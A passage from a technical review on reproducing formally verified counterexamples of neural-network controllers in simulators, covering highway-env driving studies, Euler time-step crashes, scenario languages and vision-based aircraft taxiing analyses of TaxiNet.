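If the tool returned a counterexample region, the engineer can start from its representative point, as Prebet and colleagues did, or choose another. Points well inside the region are more likely to still produce the failure when the simulator differs slightly from the formal model. Suppose that, at 20 m/s, the network idles whenever the gap is at least 12 m. Idling for a second leads to a crash if the gap is below 20 m, so the region runs from 12 to 20 m. From 19.9 m, the follower barely touches the leader, and the crash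 disappears if the simulated follower brakes 1% harder than the formal model assumes. From 15 m, it would have to brake about 14% harder to avoid the crash. Close to 12 m, a slight error in the measured distance could make the network brake. Testing several points spread across the region is better still, because it can show whether the failure occurs in simulation throughout the region or only in part of it.

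#### Filling in what the model omitted

Zhong and colleagues sort the parameters of a driving scenario into five layers: the road and its surface, traffic signs and lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, the road users and their movements, and the weather and light. The two-car counterexample determines only part of the fourth layer. The simplest starting point is to match the formal model's assumptions as closely as possible, which here means a straight, level, dry road without other traffic. The engineer can then change one setting at a time. If the first run takes place on a wet bend in fog and the cars don't crash, it will be hard to tell why. Simulation studies often vary few of the layers anyway. At least 15 of the 32 works in the survey vary only the road users.

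The controller may also have memory. A recurrent network, for example, carries values over from one call to the next, and a filter may average the last few distance measurements. The simulated controller must start with the same stored values as in the counterexample, or it may choose a different action in the same traffic situation.

Getting the cars to the starting state can take extra work. In Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, every simulated vehicle starts from a standstill, to match driving simulators such as CARLA. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², a car needs 10 seconds and 100 m to reach 20 m/s. A script has to drive both cars until they are 15 m apart at the right speed and then hand the follower over to the network. If the network drives from the beginning, it may keep the gap above 15 m. The crash then doesn't occur, but the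 run gives the engineer some evidence about whether the state is reachable.

#### Replaying the other road users

After a query about a single call, the engineer also has to script the leader's braking. If the leader never brakes, the same start produces no collision, because the gap never falls below 15 m. The follower brakes one second after the network's decision, so the cars collide only if the leader starts braking in the first quarter of that second. A leader controlled by the simulator's ordinary traffic model will seldom brake in that window, and Prebet and colleagues saw many more crashes when they made the front car do an emergency stop.

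A longer counterexample may contain a sequence of actions by other road users. The engineer can replay them at fixed times or tie them to events, for example by having the leader brake when the gap reaches 15 m. Fixed times reproduce the counterexample exactly as long as the simulated cars move as they do in the formal model. After 20 seconds of slightly different motion, the leader may brake on schedule but in the wrong place, so event triggers are often more reliable for long sequences.

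#### Matching the control frequency

The network must run as often in the simulator as in the formal model. In the example, it runs once a second. If the simulator calls it every 0.2 seconds, the network can detect on its second call that the leader is slowing down. If it brakes then, the follower has lost only 4 m and the cars stop 11 m apart. To cause the crash, the network would have to idle for more than 0.75 seconds, or four calls in a row.

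A proof often assumes only that the controller runs at least once every T seconds, and the counterexample relies on the longest permitted delay. If the real controller normally runs every 0.2 seconds and takes a full second only when its computer is overloaded, the engineer should simulate both timings. A crash only at the slower timing suggests that a faster or more reliable computer could fix the problem, as could a better network.

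### Scenario languages

Engineers can write the finished set-up in a scenario language, which makes it easier to repeat, vary and move between simulators. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish operational languages, in which the engineer specifies in detail how each scenario runs, from declarative languages, in which the engineer states what should happen and leaves the details to a tool. OpenSCENARIO XML and Scenic are operational, while OpenSCENARIO DSL is declarative. OpenSCENARIO XML describes one concrete scenario at a time. Scenic also supports probabilities, so one program can place the leader at a new random distance between 12 and 20 m ahead for each run.

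An overtaking manoeuvre in OpenSCENARIO DSL takes about a dozen lines. One car starts 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, moves to the lane on the left, passes it, and finishes 5 to 10 m ahead in the original lane. The description does not specify steering angles or exact times, so many different drives satisfy it.

RoadLogic, which Bartocci and colleagues released as open-source software, turns such a description into a simulation. It first translates the description into a state machine whose transitions carry conditions, such as "the first car is now in the left lane". A logic solver then searches for a plan on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide, using time steps of, for example, one second. The plan gives each car waypoints, and a motion planner drives the simulated cars between them along paths that real cars could follow. A monitor then checks the recorded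 trace against the state machine. If the trace doesn't satisfy the description, RoadLogic rejects the run and makes a new plan.

The monitor helps reproduce counterexamples because it separates runs in which the predicted situation arose from those in which it did not. If the leader never came within 15 m, a run without a crash does not test the prediction. The team tested RoadLogic on seven descriptions of following, overtaking, changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. With fixed parameters, all 70 runs satisfied their descriptions, and most took a few minutes to produce. But the runs for each description were similar, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing only the last step of the old one. When the team drew starting distances and other parameters at random, the runs varied more, but some failed the monitor's check and others timed out.

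RoadLogic could not generate the whole two-car crash by itself, because its planning rules forbid collisions and don't let a car stop completely once it has set off. It could bring the cars to the dangerous starting state, but the network under test and a braking script would then have to take over. The part of OpenSCENARIO DSL that RoadLogic supports applies conditions only at the beginning or end of each stretch of driving, so the engineer has to make the braking a separate stretch to set the moment when the leader brakes.

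### The robustness value

Once a run is complete, a program can calculate the robustness value, ρ, from its trace. If the specification is that a quantity x always stays above a limit c, ρ is the smallest margin at any time t during the run:

ρ = min<sub>t</sub> (x(t) − c)

If x only has to exceed c at some point, ρ is the largest margin instead. Two requirements joined by "and" have the smaller of their two values, two joined by "or" have the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. These rules also work for nested requirements. In one of the falsification problems, five cars drive in a line, and for every moment in the first 70 seconds, the distance between the last two must reach 15 within the next 30 seconds. For each moment, the program takes the largest distance in the following 30 seconds and subtracts 15. ρ is the smallest of the results.

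*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) calls this kind of value a "vertical margin" and also discusses time robustness, which concerns how far the signal could shift in time. The two-car crash has little time robustness, because it does not happen if the leader brakes more than a quarter of a second later.

For the two cars, x is the clear gap and c is zero, so ρ is the smallest gap. In the formal model, the cars are points that can pass through each other, and ρ is −5 m in the crash. Solid cars in a simulator stop or bounce when they touch, so the recorded gap may never fall below zero, even in a crash. The engineer can still detect the crash by requiring a gap of at least 1 m, which gives ρ = −1 m on contact, or by also reading the simulator's collision sensor.

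Values of ρ are hard to compare if a specification mixes different quantities. Engine speed varies by thousands of revolutions per minute and road speed by tens of kilometres per hour, so in a combined requirement engine speed can mask any change in road speed. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem. ForeSee, one of the tools in their competition, avoids comparing the two numbers directly.

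#### Independent checks of whole runs

The falsification competition validates entire simulation runs rather than single calls, as in the neural-network competition. Participants run their tools on their own computers and submit the starting conditions, the input signals over time, the expected verdict and, if available, ρ. The organisers check that the inputs stay within the permitted ranges, that the verdict is correct and that ρ agrees with it. They introduced this step in 2021, and the *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* mentions that it uncovered several issues.

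Some of the disagreements in the 2026 results have ordinary causes. In one problem, the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs did, but some came so close that the exported file contained exactly 61.2, and the validator rejected them. Another tool, FalCAuN, samples the signals only at fixed intervals, every five seconds for the line of cars. It can therefore miss a moment when a requirement is briefly met, and the validator did not confirm some of the violations it reported. For two requirements on a fuel controller, the tool Part-X reported violations in all 20 trials, and the validator confirmed none of them. Khandait and colleagues don't explain that result, and they plan to check the validator for bugs.

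An engineer can apply the same checks to a formally predicted failure. It helps to save the inputs at full precision and to have a separate program calculate the verdict, so that an error in the original tool doesn't carry over.

### Criteria for reproduction

A crash in the simulator does not by itself confirm the prediction. The table below lists the predicted run and several variations, with ρ calculated from the formal model's simple equations.

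| Run | ρ |
|---|---|
| As predicted: 15 m gap, leader brakes, follower idles for 1 s | −5 m |
| Follower brakes at once | +15 m |
| Leader never brakes | +15 m |
| Leader brakes 0.5 s later | +5 m |
| Network runs every 0.2 s and brakes on its second call | +11 m |
| Cars start 25 m apart | +5 m |

The simulation run must violate the same specification as the counterexample. If the counterexample predicts a collision, a run in which the following car only brakes too sharply for comfort doesn't count, even if another requirement forbids such braking.

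The violation must also have the same cause. The trace should show the network choosing "idle" while the leader brakes, then the gap closing at about the predicted rate. In the formal model, the gap is 12.5 m after one second and shrinks by 5 m every second after that.

The failure should recur when the engineer repeats the run. Simulators often include random sensor noise or traffic, and some give slightly different results each time because of how the computer schedules its work. A single crash or safe run could therefore be a coincidence. Even ten independent safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

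Failures should also be more frequent from the counterexample's start than from similar starts that the formal model predicts to be safe. A start with a 25 m gap is a suitable comparison because the follower can idle for a second and still stop 5 m behind the leader. If the cars crash in 18 of 20 runs from 15 m and in one of 20 from 25 m, the formal model has identified something specific about the shorter gap. If they crash in 18 of 20 runs from both, the simulated car probably has a more general fault, such as weak brakes, and the prediction may have been right by accident.

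Finally, another action should have prevented the failure. The engineer can test this by restarting from the same state and replacing the network's choice with immediate braking. In the example, the cars then stay 15 m apart, so the network's decision caused the crash. If the leader were travelling at only 10 m/s, it would stop in 10 m, leaving the follower 25 m in which to stop. The follower needs 40 m even if it brakes at once, so no controller could prevent that crash by braking, and the engineer could learn nothing from it about the network's choice in that state. The engineer would have to examine earlier moments to find out how the follower got so close at that speed.

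## When the formal model and the simulator disagree

A formally predicted crash may fail to appear in simulation, or appear for the wrong reason, because the simulator breaks an assumption of the formal model. Prebet and colleagues call such differences the model-to-simulation gap, and their highway study describes one in detail. The study responds to a challenge for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. A team in Düsseldorf supplied a written specification of a self-driving car, a set-up for the open-source simulator highway-env, and several driving agents trained in it. Prebet and colleagues built their formal model from the written specification, which should have described the car in the simulator.

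The highway study ran into two kinds of disagreement between the simulator and the formal model. A simulator can do things the model rules out, in which case a proof about the model doesn't cover the simulation. It can also do much less than the model allows, in which case ordinary runs may never reveal a fault in the network.

### The proved safety condition

The simplified condition given earlier assumed that both cars brake equally hard. In the full model, the front car may brake as hard as b<sub>max</sub>, but the rear car can only count on a weaker braking b<sub>min</sub>. As before, d is the distance between the front bumpers, v<sub>f</sub> and v<sub>r</sub> are the speeds of the front and rear cars, L is the length of a car and T is the longest time between two decisions. If the cars are at least L apart, the rear car may choose an acceleration a (negative for braking) when

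d + v<sub>f</sub>²/2b<sub>max</sub> > L + S

where S is the distance the rear car may need to stop. It depends on a:

- If the car brakes at b<sub>min</sub> or harder, S = v<sub>r</sub>²/2b<sub>min</sub>. The proof uses b<sub>min</sub> even if the car is braking harder at the moment, because it may not be able to keep that up.
- If it brakes more gently but will still stop within T, S = v<sub>r</sub>²/2|a|.
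- Otherwise the car may have to wait for its next decision before braking properly, and S = v<sub>r</sub>²/2b<sub>min</sub> + (1 + a/b<sub>min</sub>)(v<sub>r</sub>T + aT²/2).

In the last formula, v<sub>r</sub>T + aT²/2 is the distance covered before the next decision. The factor in front of it accounts for the change in speed, which lengthens or shortens the braking that follows.

The network scores three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate) rather than choosing an acceleration directly, and the car carries out the action with the highest score. The team used KeYmaera X to prove that the original proof covers everything a controller of this kind can do if it obeys the condition. They then used a technique called ModelPlex to turn the model into a formula that a program can check for a single input and output. The formula contained quantities that aren't among the network's inputs,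 such as the time since the last decision, so the team proved that a simpler formula without them is equivalent.

The resulting requirement covers every state in which braking at once would keep the cars apart. In these states, the network may always brake, but may hold speed or accelerate only if the gap is large enough. With the study's values for the other constants (T = 1 s, and 5 m/s² for both the front car's braking and the rear car's acceleration), the clear gap between two cars at 20 m/s must be greater than the following:

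| Action of the rear car | It can count on 5 m/s² of braking | It can count on 3 m/s² of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 m | 26.7 m |
| Hold speed | 20 m | 46.7 m |
| Accelerate | 45 m | 86.7 m |

If the gap is smaller than the value for braking, no action is certain to prevent a crash, so the query excludes these states.

This requirement contains squared speeds, so the team used NCubeV, a verifier they had developed earlier that accepts polynomial conditions. It can list every counterexample region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A complete list is useful because the network meets the requirement everywhere outside those regions, but compiling it often takes longer than proving that a safe network is safe.

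### Results for the two networks

The first network, which had two layers of 256 ReLU units, never crashed in 1,000 simulations with highway-env's default traffic. That result is still consistent with a crash rate of up to about 0.3% in such runs, at 95% confidence. NCubeV then ran for 3.6 hours on the query for two cars and returned 14,917 counterexample regions.

The team started simulations from the regions' representative inputs. With the default traffic model controlling the front car, they found 538 crashes, all of which the rear car could have avoided by braking. When they made the front car brake as hard as it could, they found 3,593 crashes.

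In a separate test, the team drew 1,000 starts from which braking could still prevent a crash. The front car made an emergency stop, and the rear car, driven by the network, had only its guaranteed minimum braking. It crashed in 996 runs. The test changed both the traffic and the brakes, so it can't show how many crashes came from either change alone. When a monitor checked each action against the proved condition and replaced forbidden actions with braking, none of 1,000 runs ended in a crash.

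For the second network, the team changed the training so that a crash was avoidable from at least 80% of the starts and each surrounding car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at every decision. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 units and assumed that the rear car could always brake at the full 5 m/s². This network had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking front car. The first network had 996 crashes, but it was tested with weaker brakes, which explains part of the difference.

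NCubeV still found 11,059 regions, this time for situations with two to five cars.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 tests, default traffic | 0 | not reported |
| Crashes in 1,000 tests, front car brakes hard | 996 | 0 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to list them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes from those regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
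| Crashes from those regions, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The paper doesn't say how many runs the team made per region, so dividing the number of crashes by the number of regions may not give the crash rate per run. The number of crashes never exceeds the number of regions, which is consistent with one run per region but also with other ways of sampling. LS-Lab (2025) published the study's code with a ready-made software image, so someone could repeat the experiment and count the runs.

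The region counts can't be used to rank the networks either, because one large group of dangerous states may be split into hundreds of polytopes, and the two queries differed in the number of cars and the strength of the brakes. The counts do show that both networks had thousands of reproducible failures that 1,000 ordinary tests had missed.

### Actions that meant something else

In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. The agents supplied with the challenge instead used a scheme called DiscreteMetaAction, in which the network raises or lowers a target speed in steps of 5 m/s and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its target is 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. Similarly, as Prebet and colleagues pointed out in a talk about the study, "faster" can slow the car if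 the target is well below the current speed.

The proof doesn't apply to such a car, because it assumes that the car brakes whenever the network chooses "brake". The team therefore switched highway-env to a scheme in which each action sets the acceleration directly, and trained new networks. Their crash counts are for these new networks, so they don't show whether the supplied agents are safe.

Even the new setting was easy to get wrong. It takes two numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration. If a user enters the three intended values, −5, 0 and 5, the program accepts them but uses only the first two as limits, so the car can never accelerate.

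A limited choice of target speeds had already caused problems for the Düsseldorf group behind the challenge. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the group, reports that earlier agents on a three-lane highway never drove slower than 20 m/s. The default settings offered only targets of 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so an agent stuck behind slower cars in every lane could not avoid hitting one. After Vu allowed targets from 0 to 40 m/s and adjusted the rewards, the share of runs without a crash rose from 45.4% to 93.0% for one agent and from 78.5% to 98.0% for another. The new rewards may account for some of the improvement, but an engineer who saw only the first figures could easily have blamed the network for crashes that the available actions made unavoidable.

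### Traffic that almost never braked hard

The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model by default, according to the documentation hosted by Farama. Researchers designed this model to study traffic jams, and its cars keep their distance smoothly and rarely need to brake hard. In the formal model, however, the front car can brake with full force at any moment.

This difference affects training as well as testing. A network trained by reinforcement learning learns little about events it almost never experiences, so training gave the first network little incentive to leave room for an emergency stop. The default set-up also always gave it full braking power, which is more than the specification guarantees. Testing the network in the same traffic could not expose either weakness.

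The 538 crashes with default traffic are therefore a minimum, since the front car may not have braked in the other runs. The proof covers a worst case in which the front car brakes with full force, and the 3,593 crashes with a braking front car show that the network handles this case badly. They don't show how common such crashes would be on a road, which depends partly on how often real drivers brake that hard.

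### A narrow range of starting states

The second network had trained with emergency stops and passed 1,000 tests that included them, yet thousands of simulations from the counterexample regions ended in crashes. The difference more likely comes from where the runs began, since unusual traffic can't explain it. The team suspects that highway-env creates starting situations from a small part of the states the specification allows, but they did not measure how small.

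Their own method of choosing test starts would not have removed this limitation. They let the simulator generate a situation, kept it if a crash was avoidable, and otherwise tried again. This filter cannot add situations that the simulator would never generate. To get enough usable starts, they also had to lower the traffic density, which probably made close encounters rarer. NCubeV's starts come from the whole set of permitted states, including combinations of speed and distance that the simulator seldom or never generates.

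It remains uncertain how many of the second network's counterexamples could arise during a drive, because the simulations began in the reported states.

### Crashes created by time steps

Some of the second network's crashes should have been impossible. To check whether the network caused them, the team repeated the runs with the rear car braking immediately. The car still crashed in 181 cases with default traffic and in 40 with a braking front car, although the proof guarantees that braking prevents a collision from these states.

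The cause was the way highway-env calculates motion. The formal model treats motion as continuous, while the simulator advances it in short steps of length dt. In the explicit Euler method, the program first moves a car as if its speed stayed constant for the whole step, and only then reduces the speed. A car that brakes at b therefore travels b·dt²/2 too far in every step. It needs v/(b·dt) steps to stop from speed v, so its total stopping distance is

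v²/2b + v·dt/2

The first term is the exact distance and the second is the error.

Suppose a car at 25 m/s follows one at 15 m/s with a clear gap of 40.3 m, and both brake at 5 m/s². The follower needs 62.5 m to stop and the leader needs 22.5 m, so the gap shrinks by 40 m and the follower stops 0.3 m behind the leader. The table shows what the simulator would calculate instead.

| Time step | Follower's stopping distance | Leader's stopping distance | Final gap |
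|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 62.50 m | 22.50 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.01 s | 62.63 m | 22.58 m | 0.25 m |
| 1/15 s | 63.33 m | 23.00 m | −0.03 m (collision) |
| 0.1 s | 63.75 m | 23.25 m | −0.20 m (collision) |

The default time step in highway-env is 1/15 s. The team ran one of their own cases at 10 and 100 steps per second and found the same pattern, in which the crash at 10 steps per second disappeared at 100. They call such events "Euler crashes".

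The error in the gap is (v<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>)·dt/2, so it vanishes if both cars start braking from the same speed. It matters only when the predicted outcome is very close, but a verifier produces many close cases because its regions extend to the limit of what braking can prevent. Other ways of stepping can hide a crash instead. If the program reduces the speed before moving the car, every stopping distance comes out too short by the same amount. With a gap of 39.8 m and steps of 0.1 s, the follower would appear to stop 0.3 m short of the leader but would actually hit it.

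Euler crashes are a small part of the study's results. The 181 cases in default traffic were about 4% of the second network's crashes there, and the 40 cases with a braking front car were about 0.5%. With finer steps, the crash caused by the network's own choice remained in almost all cases, even where the crash under emergency braking disappeared. The paper doesn't explain why default traffic produced more Euler crashes, even though a front car that brakes less should leave the follower more room.

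An engineer can test for this artefact by rerunning a simulated crash with a time step ten times smaller. This takes about ten times as much computing, but only the close cases need it. If the result changes, the original time step was too coarse to decide the case.

### Other work on the same challenge

Several teams used the challenge to build safety shields, programs that check the agent's chosen action and replace it if it looks dangerous. Their results show further differences between formal rules and the simulator.

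Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested the supplied agents in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. The ordinary single-lane agent had no crashes in 50 runs of 100 seconds, while an agent that had been rewarded for collisions crashed in all 50. Their shield makes the car brake if the gap to the car ahead falls below the minimum distance set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for self-driving cars. Prebet and colleagues' condition requires the same distance before a car may accelerate. With the shield, neither single-lane agent crashed.

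The team had first used a model checker to verify that their rules choose "slower" whenever the measured gap is too small. On a three-lane highway, the shielded car still crashed once in 50 runs with the collision-seeking agent. Highway-env reported only the four nearest cars ahead, which did not include the car directly in front until the agent overtook a car in another lane. Until then, the verified rule worked correctly on the gaps it received but had no measurement of the gap to the car directly in front. When the agent made two decisions a second instead of one, the team saw no crashes in two further sets of 50 runs.

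The same team read the simulator's code, experimented with the simulator, and found that the agent can detect cars only up to 200 m ahead. At the challenge's top speed of 40 m/s, a car guaranteed only 3 m/s² of braking needs 267 m to stop. If the traffic ahead is stationary, the car will detect it too late, however good its network is. The formal model has no such limit, because its controller always receives the other car's position.

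Vu ran into the same limit with a shield based on the same safety distance. In 1,000 runs with a collision-seeking agent, 98.7% ended without a crash, and most of the crashes happened at top speed, when the car couldn't see far enough ahead to stop. With an older shield that used fixed distances, 23.9% ended without a crash. The two shields had performed almost identically with the two ordinary agents, at 100% and 99.9%, because ordinary runs contained too few dangerous moments to reveal a large difference, as with the first highway network.

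Another approach is to update the formal model before each decision. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a shield that copies the simulator's current state into a formal model, then checks the agent's preferred actions in turn until one passes. The shield looks ahead only as far as the next decision, so small errors in the model have little time to build up. It requires that the time to collision never fall below 2 seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed, so two cars at the same speed meet the requirement however close they are. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, the shield would let the rear car hold its speed, but the condition of Prebet and colleagues would already forbid it. Two tools can therefore disagree about a state even if their equations of motion are identical.

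*On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) instead examines how well an agent's safety guarantees withstand disturbances in its surroundings. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses the gap between a proof that assumes exact numbers and a controller that calculates with limited precision.

### Which side to correct

Prebet and colleagues treated the formal model as correct and the simulator as the source of the problem throughout their study. They concluded that highway-env, in its current form, is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. But they warn that the simulator is not always at fault, and they question their own decision to change what "brake" does in the simulator. They could have written a different formal model with target speeds instead. They changed the simulator because the written specification supported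 their reading, and they note that such a document may not always be available.

The mismatch was large enough to affect one of the team's own safety tools, a shield that normally checks whether the surroundings behave as the formal model predicts and steps in only if they do. In highway-env this check would have failed in most situations and left the shield switched off, so the team reduced it to testing whether a crash was still avoidable. They also had to loosen the speed limits in the check because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

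## Failures that depend on what the machine perceives

The networks in the highway study received positions and speeds as exact numbers. Many machines have to estimate such quantities from a camera, which makes their failures much harder to predict. A formal model needs a formula for every part of the closed loop. Engineers have good formulas for how an aircraft turns with its nose wheel, but nobody can write one for the image its camera will record, because the pixels depend on the light, the weather, the wear on the paint and everything else in view. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method exists for mathematically describing the range of real images a system might encounter. Perception also matters in the hardware tests described later, where the problems include lidar reflections on a small racing car and a missed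 pedestrian on a test track.

Even a tiny image has too many possible combinations of pixel values to check directly. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) analysed a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway from images of 8 × 16 pixels. The analysis divided the aircraft's position and heading into 128 intervals each, which gave 16,384 cells to check. Dividing the value of each of the 128 pixels in the same way would give about 10<sup>270</sup> cells. Nearly all of them would be meaningless noise, and no formula identifies the ones that look like a runway.

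### Substitutes for the camera

Formal analysis replaces the camera, or both the camera and the network, with a simpler model. This choice determines what information a predicted failure contains, and so how much an engineer has to add before simulating it.

| Substitute | A predicted failure contains | The analysis can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric sensor model | A state and a range for each pixel | Shadows, glare, dirt and anything else outside the geometry |
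| Error bound | A state and the size of a misjudgement | Larger errors in conditions nobody measured |
| Error probabilities | A probability of failure | Mistakes that persist from one image to the next |
| Generative network | A state and a generated image | Scenes absent from the training images |

A geometric sensor model uses perspective to calculate where known objects appear in the image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) starts from a range of movements of the objects in a scene, calculates bounds for each pixel, and carries them through the controller and the equations of motion. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on every image a camera could record from a continuous range of positions. Its scenes consist of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that together reproduce a place. If the blobs come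 from photographs taken on a clear morning, the scene lacks the afternoon's shadows unless someone adds them.

With an error bound, the tool can analyze the control loop without images. The engineer assumes, for example, that the network never misjudges the aircraft's position by more than 1 m, and the tool tries to prove the loop safe for every error up to that size. A counterexample might be "the network places the aircraft 1 m too far left for five seconds". To reproduce it, the engineer has to find a scene that causes this error, but such a scene may not exist.

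### Error probabilities

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. A camera on the right wing supplies the images. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error p, which is the distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle from the centreline in degrees. In the version that Katz and colleagues analysed, the steering angle is

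φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

At the taxiing speed of 5 m/s, a brief misreading does little harm, but a persistent one shifts the whole path because the controller stops correcting once the estimates of p and θ are both zero. If the network always estimates the aircraft to be 3 m further right than it is, the aircraft settles 3 m to the left of the centreline.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and the network with measured error frequencies. Boeing gave them 11,108 images with the true position and heading for each. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, ran TaxiNet on all the images, and counted its answers. These are the results for heading:

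| True heading | Network's answer: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The team suggest that the network may do worse on headings to the right because of the camera's position. They combined the frequencies, the controller and a simplified description of the aircraft's motion in a model, and analysed it with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

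A short calculation with the published model shows how the errors combine. An aircraft on the centreline that points straight ahead should stay straight, but with these frequencies it does so at only 61% of decisions. At 27% it turns right, mostly because the network wrongly estimates that it is heading left. It then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again at the next decision, which in the model takes it past the permitted 35°. The chance of both right turns is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

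The model draws a new error at every step, independently of the last one. On a real taxiway, consecutive images are nearly identical, so the network will often repeat its mistake. A 30% error rate could mean occasional errors everywhere or constant errors in a few places, and constant errors are more likely to take the aircraft off the taxiway. The prediction also doesn't include an image, so there is no particular situation to replay. The team did not replay any failures in a rendering simulator and left validation through hardware simulations to future work.

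A check on the network's internal values reduced the errors. It rejects images that the network is likely to misclassify, and the system then takes another picture. About 82% of the images passed the check, and the network classified the heading correctly on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. The check also lowered the calculated probability of failure.

Averaging over all images can hide the conditions in which a system is most likely to fail. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The team then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, given at least a 90% probability that it starts centred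 and straight. In the worst case, this was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. With all images pooled, it was 30.7%, about ten times the figure for bright light and just over half the figure for the dark. Like Păsăreanu and colleagues, they did not replay failures in a rendering simulator, but their result gives engineers a reason to simulate poor light.

These probabilities apply only where the network makes errors about as often as it did on the measured images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check this. The method gives each error probability a range instead of a single value, then uses data from a new environment to calculate how likely it is that the true probabilities there lie within the ranges. An engineer might, for example, be 95% confident that the model applies and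 know that, if it does, at least 99% of runs will be safe. In tests with a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

### Working backwards from the edge of the runway

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) kept the images and used sampling instead of a formula. They rendered the camera's view in the flight simulator X-Plane from about a million states, combining 101 values each for distance from the centreline, distance along the runway and heading. TaxiNet and the steering formula turned each image into an action, which gave a table of the aircraft's action in every sampled state.

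From the table, they calculated a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within a given time. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the edge of the runway, negative if the aircraft is already off it. The value of a state is

V(x) = min<sub>τ</sub> l(x(τ))

where x(τ) is the aircraft's state τ seconds after starting from x. V is therefore the robustness value ρ of a run from x, for the specification "stay on the runway". The tube contains every state where V is zero or negative.

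The calculation starts with V = l and works backwards in time instead of simulating each run separately. It gives each state the smaller of its own margin and the value of the state the aircraft reaches next. Many possible runs pass through the same state, but its image needs rendering only once. The whole analysis took 6.5 hours, while the team estimated that simulating a run from every state would have taken 67.5 days.

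Repeating the calculation for an ideal network that always outputs the true position and heading showed that some states near the edge still led off the runway, because the aircraft had no room to turn. The additional failures with TaxiNet must therefore come from perception errors.

Several of them had identifiable causes in the image:

- From some starts on the right-hand side, about 110 m along the runway, the network mistook a side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the team covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same start.
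- At night, the aircraft also succeeded from that start, because the marking was too dark to see. When the team pasted the brighter morning marking into the night image, the network's position error grew.
- From other starts near the left edge, the aircraft succeeded in the morning but left the runway at night, when the centreline was too dim.
- Failures were more common to the right of the centreline, where the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway.

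The team replayed examples of these failures in X-Plane, and the aircraft left the runway as predicted. The patch test also meets the requirement that a reproduction should have the predicted cause. But X-Plane also supplied the images used for the prediction, so the replays confirm that the calculation was accurate enough between the sampled states but don't test whether X-Plane depicts the runway correctly.

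Random testing would probably have found the marking failure eventually, but it needed 145 simulations on average to produce one case. The difference in computing time grows with the number of variables. For a wheeled robot in an office building, the team sampled 24 million combinations of position, heading and speed in 6.5 days. They estimated that simulating every run would have taken about 11,000 days. Replays in the building simulator showed the robot driving into a glass door with the floor visible through it, and trying to pass through gaps narrower than itself. It also drove into a wall that its network apparently treated as open space. After the team changed the wall's colour, the network routed the robot across the floor instead.

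### Shadows, intersections and dim light

A search in the simulator can find perception failures without a substitute for the camera. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in X-Plane with VerifAI, a toolkit for falsification and related tasks. Their search varied the starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Some runs started up to 8 m away, so the team gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

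In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this specification 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the team reran the counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the specification, so the estimates had caused all of the failures.

Plots of ρ against each condition suggested that particular image features caused the failures. The aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off at around 1,450 m, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated, and the team noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the image at those times. When they reran those afternoons with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the fluctuations disappeared.

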